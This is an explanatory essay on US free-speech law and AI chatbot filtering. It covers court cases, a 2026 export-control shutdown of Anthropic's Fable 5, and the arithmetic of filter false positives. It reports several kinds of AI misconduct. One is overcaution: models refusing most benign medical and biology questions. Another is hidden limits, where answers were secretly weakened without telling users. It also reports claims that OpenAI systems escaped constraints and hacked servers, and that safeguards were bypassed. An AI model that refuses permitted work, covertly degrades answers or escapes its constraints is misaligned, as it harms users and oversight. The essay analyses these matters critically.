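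She also ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, that it had no way to report problems and that its characters imitated human habits, such as stuttering and saying "uhm". An age check limits who may use a service without limiting what it may discuss. The human habits are harder to classify, because Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, which they could only do in words.

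Advocates read the order differently. The Tech Justice Law Project, which took Garcia's side, announced that the First Amendment "does not apply here", which overstates a ruling that left the question open. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses the words "at this stage" and suggests that the defence lawyers probably took them as an invitation to try again. The free speech group FIRE filed a brief arguing that Conway had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. The case then settled, according to Barthold, so Conway's provisional ruling remains the decision of a single trial judge.

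A firm answer on whether chatbot output is protected speech would affect many other lawsuits. If it is, most injury claims would probably fail unless the victim could prove unlawful incitement to violence, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. xAI is challenging a ban that applies in advance, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", and a judge has twice refused to suspend it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

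Florida wants to use the product theory to restrict AI in advance. Its attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called a dangerous product, and in September 2026 he asked a state court for emergency restrictions on ChatGPT. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that his grounds included incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers. He asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval, according to *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Such an order would apply before a model had produced any answers. The choice between product and speech matters most here, because American officials routinely approve drugs in advance but can almost never require approval for a book.

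### An order to cut off one user

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a California court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. She said the chatbot had fed his delusions and that he had used it to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Police had arrested him in January on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A criminal court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but then ordered his release because the state was slow to transfer him there. In her emergency request, *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe asked the judge to bar OpenAI from giving him access to any of its products and to make the company ensure that he had not opened new accounts.

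On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, the day before Doe sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order therefore made no immediate difference to the man, but it barred OpenAI from restoring his account before the hearing.

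OpenAI objected that the order might violate the man's rights. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, and argued that an order barring someone from using ChatGPT for any purpose was similarly far too broad. Volokh, whose research assistant followed the hearing, reported this argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). As he understood it, the judge did not discuss the man's free speech rights. Doe's lawyers had not discussed them in their request either, according to his earlier post, *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). The man could not raise them himself because he was not a party to the case.

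The order resembles a prior restraint in some respects. If people use ChatGPT to write and learn, Kahn stopped one man from doing so before anyone had considered what he might write or read next. Redish would object that the man never had a full hearing. But unlike Near, this man could still write and publish without OpenAI. Volokh thinks such an emergency order may be justifiable, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell, but he doubts that a judge can issue one in a separate case where that person has no chance to speak.

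### When officials lean on a company

If OpenAI had decided on its own to ban the man, he would have had no First Amendment claim. When a judge orders the ban, the state is responsible for it. The state may also be responsible if officials only threaten a company, as Rhode Island's commission did in *Bantam Books*.

The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged them to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association and other gun groups. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring such groups. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade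 companies to drop it, but she may not use her power to coerce them into punishing or suppressing the group's views. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her message as a threat, and whether she mentioned any penalty.

If a state official investigating an AI company hints that the investigation will end if the company's chatbot stops discussing a ballot measure, a court could hold the official responsible for the resulting filter, even though the company would write and run it. A public speech urging AI companies to be careful would not make an official responsible for their filters, and neither would a company's own guess that a stricter filter might please the government.

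Florida officials tried this kind of pressure on broadcasters in October 2024, when they threatened television stations with criminal charges over a 30-second advertisement for abortion rights. At least one station stopped showing it, according to Reason. Judge Mark Walker then barred the state from going after the stations, writing, "It's the First Amendment, stupid" (quoted in News4JAX, *‘It’s the First Amendment, stupid’*, 2024). The group that paid for the advertisement could sue because it knew about the threats, but a chatbot user whose request was refused probably would not know about any such threats.

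*Vullo* also helps only if the material the official wants to suppress has some First Amendment protection. If Atkinson and colleagues are right, an official could threaten an AI company over its chatbot's answers with much less risk of losing in court. This is a serious drawback of their position, because officials who want to hide criticism could do it through the chatbots that many people now use to find information.

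### What remains if the law does not apply

Even if courts decide that chatbot answers are not speech, a mistaken refusal would still keep the person with the headache from learning which cleaners are dangerous together. Errors, secret rules and the lack of an appeal harm users no matter who imposes the block.

Doe's account describes errors in both directions. She says OpenAI's safety systems flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and banned it. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban after a careful review. The next day it reversed itself, restored his access and apologised for the inconvenience. When Doe later reported him for stalking her, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Doe had no part in the man's appeal, though she had more to lose from a wrong decision than he did.

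Her lawyers also treated a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as evidence of violent plans. Volokh looked at the exhibits and guessed that the conversation was about the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnoea can deprive a foetus of oxygen. If Volokh is right, lawyers with time to study the file misread the title, and a classifier or a hurried reviewer could easily do the same.

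Some reasons for distrusting government censors do not apply to companies. OpenAI cannot jail a banned user for going to a competitor, and it has less reason than a government to hide criticism of officials. But the case for explaining decisions and correcting mistakes does not depend on whether the thing being refused is speech. American law, for example, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

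A legislature could require similar explanations from AI companies, but strong speech rights might make this difficult. If guardrails are editorial choices, as Barthold argues, a company could object that the state has no more right to demand reasons for a refusal than to ask a newspaper why it rejected a letter. Atkinson and colleagues warn that courts might even treat a requirement to report how often filters are triggered as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Strong speech rights best protect users from filters imposed by the state, but they could also make it harder for the state to help users blocked by a company's own filters.

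## The case for blocking only under fair procedures

A fifth group would let a government block some expression in advance, but only if it can promptly justify each block to an independent judge. American courts developed procedures for this in film censorship cases, and governments must follow them when they require people to get permission before they speak. An agency that licensed AI models might have to follow them too, but that depends on whether models or their outputs are speech, which is unsettled. A company that filters its own chatbot doesn't have to follow the procedures, but it could usefully copy several.

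### What film censors had to prove

Anyone who wanted to show a film in Maryland first had to submit it to the State Board of Censors. The board rejected films it considered obscene, likely to corrupt morals or likely to incite crime, and the last category included any film that taught people how to use narcotics.

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, tested this law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*, an encyclopedia article, describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but a court still convicted Freedman for not submitting it.

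Four years before Freedman's case, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to hold that requiring films to be submitted in advance is always unconstitutional. Freedman accepted that decision and challenged the way Maryland's board worked. He could do this without having applied for a licence, because the Court lets people challenge a licensing law that gives officials too much power even if they could have got a licence by applying.

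In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Ronald Freedman's conviction for showing a film without first submitting it to the state censorship board. Justice Brennan's opinion describes what happened when the board rejected a film. The board had no deadline for its decision. After a rejection, the exhibitor could ask at least two board members to watch the film again, then appeal to a city court and finally to the state's highest court. He had to persuade the judges at each stage that the film was lawful, and he could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case that recorded the delay, the first court took four months to rule, and final vindication took six.

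Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. This suggests that the board often went too far, though exhibitors probably appealed only when they expected to win. Most had little reason to appeal, because one film was seldom worth a lawsuit to a cinema and a distributor could show it in most of the country without prior approval.

Brennan allowed film licensing to continue under certain conditions. The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. He must also either license it or go to court within a short period fixed by law. Until the judge rules, any ban may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed time that allows a sound decision. The court must then reach a final decision promptly. Brennan suggested that exhibitors might submit films well before their opening dates, so that disputes could be resolved before any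 showing was missed.

He gave no figure for how quickly a censor had to act. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for Chicago to take before going to court. The city's ordinance also failed because it did not provide for a prompt decision by the trial judge.

Within two years of *Freedman*, every state that still censored films had stopped except Maryland, according to MTSU. Maryland rewrote its law to meet the new conditions and kept censoring until 1981. People who want fair procedures can point to the states that stopped, apparently because censorship wasn't worth the trouble once officials had to justify it. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought no film censorship was acceptable, however quick. Maryland's experience supports his objection, since good procedures helped its board survive for another sixteen years.

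### Limits on an official's discretion

A quick decision is little protection if an official can decide however he likes. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to state a reason for refusing, but the ordinance did not limit the reasons he could give. It also let him attach any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable".

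In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this ordinance after a newspaper challenged it. The Court objected to what Brennan called the mayor's "unbridled discretion", a phrase quoted in MTSU's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co. (1988)*. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year has a reason to avoid criticising him, a danger that Oyez, a website about the Court, calls self-censorship. If the mayor does punish a hostile newspaper by refusing permission, the publisher will struggle to prove it, because the ordinance contains no standard that a judge could use to assess the refusal.

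Courts relax the *Freedman* conditions when officials are not judging the content of speech. Chicago's park authority required a permit for gatherings of more than fifty people. It granted some permits for rallies to legalise marijuana and refused others, and the organisers argued that it should have to defend each refusal in court. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The permit rule was content-neutral, meaning that it applied equally whatever the speakers wanted to say, and it served purposes such as preventing two groups from using the same field at once. Such a rule still needs clear standards, and courts must be able to review refusals. Chicago's rule listed the permitted grounds for refusal, required written reasons and gave officials at most 28 days to decide.

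European law is less hostile to prior restraint. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on a website hosted on Google Sites, a free service, because its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecommunications authority said it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court let it do so. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student who kept his academic work on an unrelated Google site, could no longer reach it, a problem much like Laura Blain's in Pennsylvania.

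In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated Yıldırım's freedom of expression. The court accepted that prior restraints can be lawful, but only under a legal framework that tightly controls their scope and gives people effective review by a court. Turkey's law did neither. The judges also faulted the Turkish court for not considering whether a narrower block was possible. *Freedman* mainly protects the person who wants to publish, while this ruling also requires officials to consider people who aren't the target of the block. It binds the states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so an American court could use it only as an example.

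### How a licence for AI models might work

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, applies the American cases to a law that would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The paper is a later version of Mark and Scher's study of approval regulation. Mark thinks such a law could be constitutional if it set clear standards, required quick decisions, gave developers access to the courts and made the government justify each refusal. If judges considered the safety tests content-neutral, they would apply the lighter rule from *Thomas*. A test of whether a model tries to deceive its operators might count as content-neutral, because it concerns the model's conduct.

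A test of whether the model will explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to call neutral, because it depends on what the answer says. Mark therefore advises lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment gives AI strong protection, but thinks a well-drafted law might still survive a court challenge. Mark relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress forbid an American group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two foreign terrorist organisations. The government did not have to show that either was planning an imminent attack. But the teachers in *Holder* knew that their students belonged to terrorist groups, whereas an AI company knows that nearly all its customers don't belong to one, so the precedent may carry less weight than Mark hopes. The institute that published the paper calls it a starting point for further work.

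Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. Rozenshtein would probably reply that the Constitution does not require this, because weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Vagle's approach is still prudent, because giving reasons and meeting deadlines is a small burden for an agency that acts fairly, and skipping these steps risks having a judge throw out the whole system years later.

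*Freedman* needs adapting for models, because a judge can watch a film and decide whether it is obscene, but nobody can read everything a model might produce. The agency would instead have to prove a claim about the model's abilities, for instance that it gives attackers substantial help they cannot get elsewhere, despite the developer's safeguards. Experts can test such claims, though they sometimes disagree about the results as sharply as the physicists did in the *Progressive* case.

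The rule about preserving the status quo also works differently for model weights and hosted models. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so a short hold before publication preserves the status quo until a judge rules. A company can switch off a hosted model at any time, so officials have less need to stop it before release, though switching it off once customers rely on it changes the status quo.

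### The events of June 2026

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had worked with the American government for nearly two years on testing models before release, although no law required a licence. In May 2026, executives from the leading AI companies were flying to Washington to watch President Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity when the White House cancelled the ceremony. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly shared some companies' fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

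Trump signed a revised version on June 2. It told officials to design a voluntary framework within two months. A classified process would measure models' hacking abilities and determine which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government early access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

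Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, after the government learned of a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

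The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules let the department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. But the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence services in a few countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country.

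It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a patient engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

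Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up afterwards. Legion also argued that the models are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

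Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access, so a measure meant to improve security interrupted the institute's testing of the models for dangers.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic had dealt with the department's concern about foreign nationals.

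No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling in Legion's case since then. The government could argue that the dispute ended when the models became available again. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the same dispute could arise again and end too quickly for a judge to rule. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *Nebraska Press*, where the order against the press had already expired.

The White House reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote then, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a participating company could still share a model with foreign governments.

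### How the June order compares with *Freedman*

*Freedman* does not apply to a review that companies can freely decline. The comparison below matters if critics are right that companies cannot freely decline. The last row comes from *Lakewood*.

| Safeguard | The June 2 order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The government must prove that a block is justified | Officials need not prove anything before asking a company to wait | Not met |
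| Officials must decide within a short, fixed time | They have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered | Not met |
| Any hold before a court rules must be brief | The government's early access lasts at most 30 days, but officials have no firm deadline for deciding who may have the model next | Partly met |
| A court must decide promptly | The order creates no procedure for going to court | Not met |
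| Clear standards must limit officials' discretion | The test that decides which models are covered is classified | Not met |

The letter of June 12 did impose a ban, so it is easier to judge. The government gave no warning, had to prove nothing to a judge and put the burden on Anthropic to seek a licence. The ban lasted 18 days, so the government acted faster than Chicago's film censors. But the ban ended when officials were satisfied, and outsiders could have made them act sooner only by winning a lawsuit. Such a lawsuit is difficult because the export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

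### A formal process or hidden licensing

The government never fully explained its reasons in public, but officials feared that criminals or foreign states would use advanced models to automate cyberattacks or speed up work on biological weapons. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone had found a way to unlock those abilities in a publicly available model, attackers might have done great damage before a judge could hold a hearing. Publishing the evidence might also have taught attackers how to unlock those abilities.

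These are good reasons for a short emergency hold and for keeping some evidence secret. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint while a court decides, and judges can read sensitive evidence in private, as they did in the Pentagon Papers case. But security does not justify hiding from the public what kinds of model the framework covers or how a company can contest a decision. Weaker models also turned out to be able to do what the report described, and an adversarial hearing might have revealed this sooner.

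Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order despite its drawbacks. A review of up to 90 days would slow developers down, and it might overwhelm the government's testers, since companies had recently released six models in three months. A classified test would also let officials favor some companies over others. They accepted these drawbacks because the alternative was a private arrangement with each company. They warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise when a threat arrived, and would overreach. The June 12 letter fits their prediction quite well. But it came only ten days after the order, when the framework did not yet exist, so it is weak evidence of whether a working framework would prevent such letters.

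Anthropic responded to the episode by asking for more regulation. It wants the rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers of advanced models, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. It also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards. Anthropic's support is partly in its own interest, because large companies can afford such a process more easily than small ones. But equal treatment would also protect a competitor that had annoyed the government.

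Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, considers the June order effectively a licensing system but prefers it to doing nothing. He thinks a formal review limited to the most powerful models may already be necessary, if the procedures make it hard to abuse. He would give the main role to a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department instead of the National Security Agency. He argues that test questions can stay secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass, but that the structure of the tests and the results should not. He wants Congress to replace the order with a statute as soon as possible.

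The harshest critics object that what followed the order did not match its wording. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. The government had approved the broad launch by July 8. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

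That inference is plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI may have agreed out of goodwill or because it shared the government's worries, and a request without a threat is lawful. The framework's secrecy is a problem here too, because outsiders cannot find out what happens to a company that refuses.

Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, gives examples of possible abuse. Officials could let the Republican Party but not the Democrats use a powerful new model before an election, or approve a release only if the company changed the model's answers about politics. There is no evidence that either has happened. But *Lakewood* did not require proof that the mayor had punished a newspaper, because the Court thought the unlimited power was itself the danger. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, similarly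 warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. EFF also objects to controls without fair standards.

A separate dispute shows why it matters who reviews the government's motives. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not reflect a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington later ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Although the courts disagreed, both made the government defend its decision.

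Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate. It would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, provided he disclosed each use, courts could review it and Congress could override it. This is close to what Anthropic and Mowshowitz want. The three differ more over how far to trust the present administration than over whether a government should ever be able to stop a release.

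### What a company could copy

The problems Brennan described in Maryland also occur with chatbots, especially the problem that people often have too little at stake to challenge a decision. Someone who wants to clean a bathroom will not spend a week contesting a refusal, just as a cinema owner would not spend six months fighting for one film.

Notice is the easiest safeguard to provide. Anthropic tells users when it blocks a request to Fable 5 and sends it to Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Without that notice, a user might assume the weaker model's answer was the best available and never know there was anything to complain about.

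Giving reasons is harder, because an explanation that helps an honest user rephrase a question also helps an attacker. A company could name the general category, such as chemical weapons, without revealing the words or the score that triggered the block. An honest user would then at least understand why the question was blocked.

An appeal over a single answer is useful only if it is nearly instant. A slower, more careful model could review the answer while the user waits, and human reviewers could handle suspended accounts, where a mistake does more harm. Human reviewers make mistakes too, as OpenAI's apparently did with the man whom Jane Doe accused of stalking her. Companies could also publish how often appeals succeed. The justices learned something about Maryland's censors from their record of defeats, although, as with films, the users who appeal are not a representative sample of all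 blocked users.

A company can put the burden of proof on itself by giving each broad block an expiry date. The team that wants to keep the block would then have to produce fresh evidence that it prevents serious harm. Anthropic already has a programme through which researchers can report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. With a similar channel for reporting harmless requests that the filter stops, its engineers would have evidence of both missed threats and wrongful blocks.

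For professionals, verified access may be more useful than any appeal. A virologist could prove her identity and purpose once, before starting a project, much as Brennan suggested that exhibitors submit films before the opening date. Anthropic does something similar when it gives selected partners Mythos 5 for defensive work. But the company then has the same discretion as Lakewood's mayor. It could favour famous universities over independent researchers, or customers over critics, and outsiders could not tell. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would reduce that risk. Verified scientists would still lose some privacy, because they would have to attach their names to questions they might have preferred to ask anonymously.

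An independent judge is the safeguard that companies will find hardest to copy, because everyone who reviews an appeal inside a company works for the organisation that built the filter. An outside panel could examine a random sample of blocked requests each month, since it could not hear every complaint. The company could agree in advance to narrow any filter that the panel found too broad.

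## How much harmless material AI filters block

An outside panel that reviewed a random sample of blocked requests would probably find that most were harmless, even if the filter was accurate, because harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful. A filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest stopped 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

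If a statute required the filter, a judge could use this ratio to decide whether the statute was overbroad. Judges have set no numerical limit, and they might tolerate a worse ratio for a filter meant to prevent epidemics than for one meant to prevent insults. The overbreadth doctrine does not bind a company that filters by choice, so such a company can use the ratio only to compare filters.

### Why an accurate filter still stops mostly harmless requests

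The number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one is

(1−h)·f / (h·d)

where, as in the cost rule, h is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks, and d is the share of harmful requests that it catches. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless per harmful |
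|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| The filter catches every harmful request | 100 | 9,999 | 100 |
| The filter catches only half of them | 50 | 9,999 | 200 |
| It wrongly blocks 0.1% instead of 1% | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 1,000 requests are harmful instead of 100 | 900 | 9,990 | 11 |
| Only 10 requests are harmful | 9 | 10,000 | 1,111 |

Cutting false positives tenfold makes the ratio of harmful to harmless requests blocked ten times better, while catching the last 10% of harmful requests barely improves it. A company cannot choose how many of its users are dangerous, but it can also improve the ratio by applying the filter where dangerous requests are more common, for example by exempting scientists whose identity it has checked.

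In practice f and d tend to rise together, because a stricter filter blocks more requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless. Suppose the company makes its filter stricter, so that it catches 99 harmful requests instead of 90 but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones instead of 1%. It now blocks 49,995 harmless requests. That is 39,996 more than before, or 4,444 for each of the nine additional harmful requests it catches. Blocking that many might be justified to prevent an epidemic, but it would be unreasonable if the harmful requests were only for rude poems.

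Laboratory tests can hide how much harmless material a filter would block, because they usually contain a far larger share of dangerous items than real traffic does. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models declined to engage with biological sequences they had been asked to screen. Opus 4.8 declined 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences, while Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. At those rates, if one sequence in 10,000 were a toxin, Opus 4.8 would decline about 860 benign sequences for each toxin it declined, and Sonnet 5 about 4,500.

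### What Fable 5's filters stopped

Anthropic's Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company blocking harmless requests on purpose. When the model launched in June 2026, its new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distill the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters were stricter than ideal and estimated that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

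Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in at least one test, the cybersecurity filter already flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build software exploits. However, those attempts were not disguised, and the safety margin exists mainly to stop disguised ones.

In response to the government's restrictions, Anthropic announced a classifier on June 30 that also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but it said that the technique the classifier stopped had exposed only routine defensive work. If that is right, the classifier prevented almost no harm, although it helped get the model back to its users.

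By contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology filter. On August 7 it announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the rules defining forbidden content, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on them. The updated filter still generally stopped harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good or harm. So for every 100 biology requests that the old filter diverted, the company was now willing to let about 85 through. This is the closest thing to a published figure for how many blocked requests were harmless, and it is a minimum because some of the other 15 presumably were harmless too.

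People outside the company tested the old filter in July. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports how Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 responded to eight sets of medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in a set modelled on the American medical licensing exam, 20.0% of those about research abstracts and 99.4% of those asking for a rare disease diagnosis. None of the other models refused more than 0.4% of the questions in any written set.

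Fable 5 missed 258 of the licensing questions, mostly by refusing, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly, so difficulty does not explain the refusals. Many refused questions across the tests concerned basic science, such as the structure of antibodies or the heart's electrical activity. On rare diseases, Fable 5 almost always refused cases of severe childhood metabolic disorders but answered more often about autoimmune diseases in adults. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused another.

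The researchers also found that their refused questions never went to a fallback model, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's launch announcement. According to the system card, people who use Anthropic's apps get the fallback automatically, but software developers who connect through the API get only a refusal unless they set up a fallback themselves.

Having a fallback model makes a large difference to how much users lose from a wrong block. On the licensing exam, Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time, scored 95.0%, while Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered. An app user whose question went to Opus 4.8 would therefore usually have lost very little. The gap was wider on a harder specialist exam, where Opus 4.8 scored 52.7% and Fable 5 scored 66.1% on the questions it answered. A hospital whose software had no fallback would have received no answer to a blocked question of either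 difficulty.

### Sessions, requests and blocked items

A filter that triggered in under 5% of sessions also refused 99.4% of one set of questions. Both figures can be right because the first is a percentage of sessions and the second is a percentage of the questions in that set.

Suppose a service has 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and its filter blocks one request in each of 40 sessions. The filter has then blocked something in 4% of sessions but only 0.2% of requests. If 38 of the 40 blocked requests were harmless, 95% of its blocks were mistakes. A company that wanted to look careful about free expression would publish the 0.2% rather than the 95% that a critic would publish.

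The rate per session is closest to what users notice, especially because one block can spoil the rest of a conversation. When a filter in Anthropic's apps switches a conversation to a weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the filters also check files, search results and the model's stored memory of the user, so words that somebody else wrote can trigger a block.

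The rate per request is better for comparing filters because sessions vary widely in length. The share of blocked requests that were harmless is closest to what a judge would want to know about overbreadth, but someone has to review the blocked requests to calculate it.

None of these averages shows which customers are blocked most. If 4% of customers are biologists, a filter could block nearly everything they ask while most customers hardly notice. Anthropic's 5% also includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions that contained a wrong block.

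### Hidden limits and visible blocks

When users asked the first version of Fable 5 for help building advanced AI models, for instance with the systems that train them, Anthropic also made the answers less useful without telling them. The company worried that its model would speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. According to the original system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, these limits "will not be visible to the user" and would affect an estimated 0.03% or so of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

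Researchers found the passage within hours of the launch and were furious. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly published models, calling it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Former Anthropic employees also criticised the limits. Within two days, the company apologised and promised that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

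*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard "can be targeted more narrowly", so the company could launch quickly with very few false positives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

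Telling users when a filter blocks them may therefore lead to broader filters. Each visible block shows an attacker roughly where the boundary lies, and a company may respond by blocking more harmless requests. In a million requests, a hidden limit that affected 0.03% would weaken 300 answers. If a visible filter had to be ten times as broad to serve the same purpose, it would block 3,000 requests.

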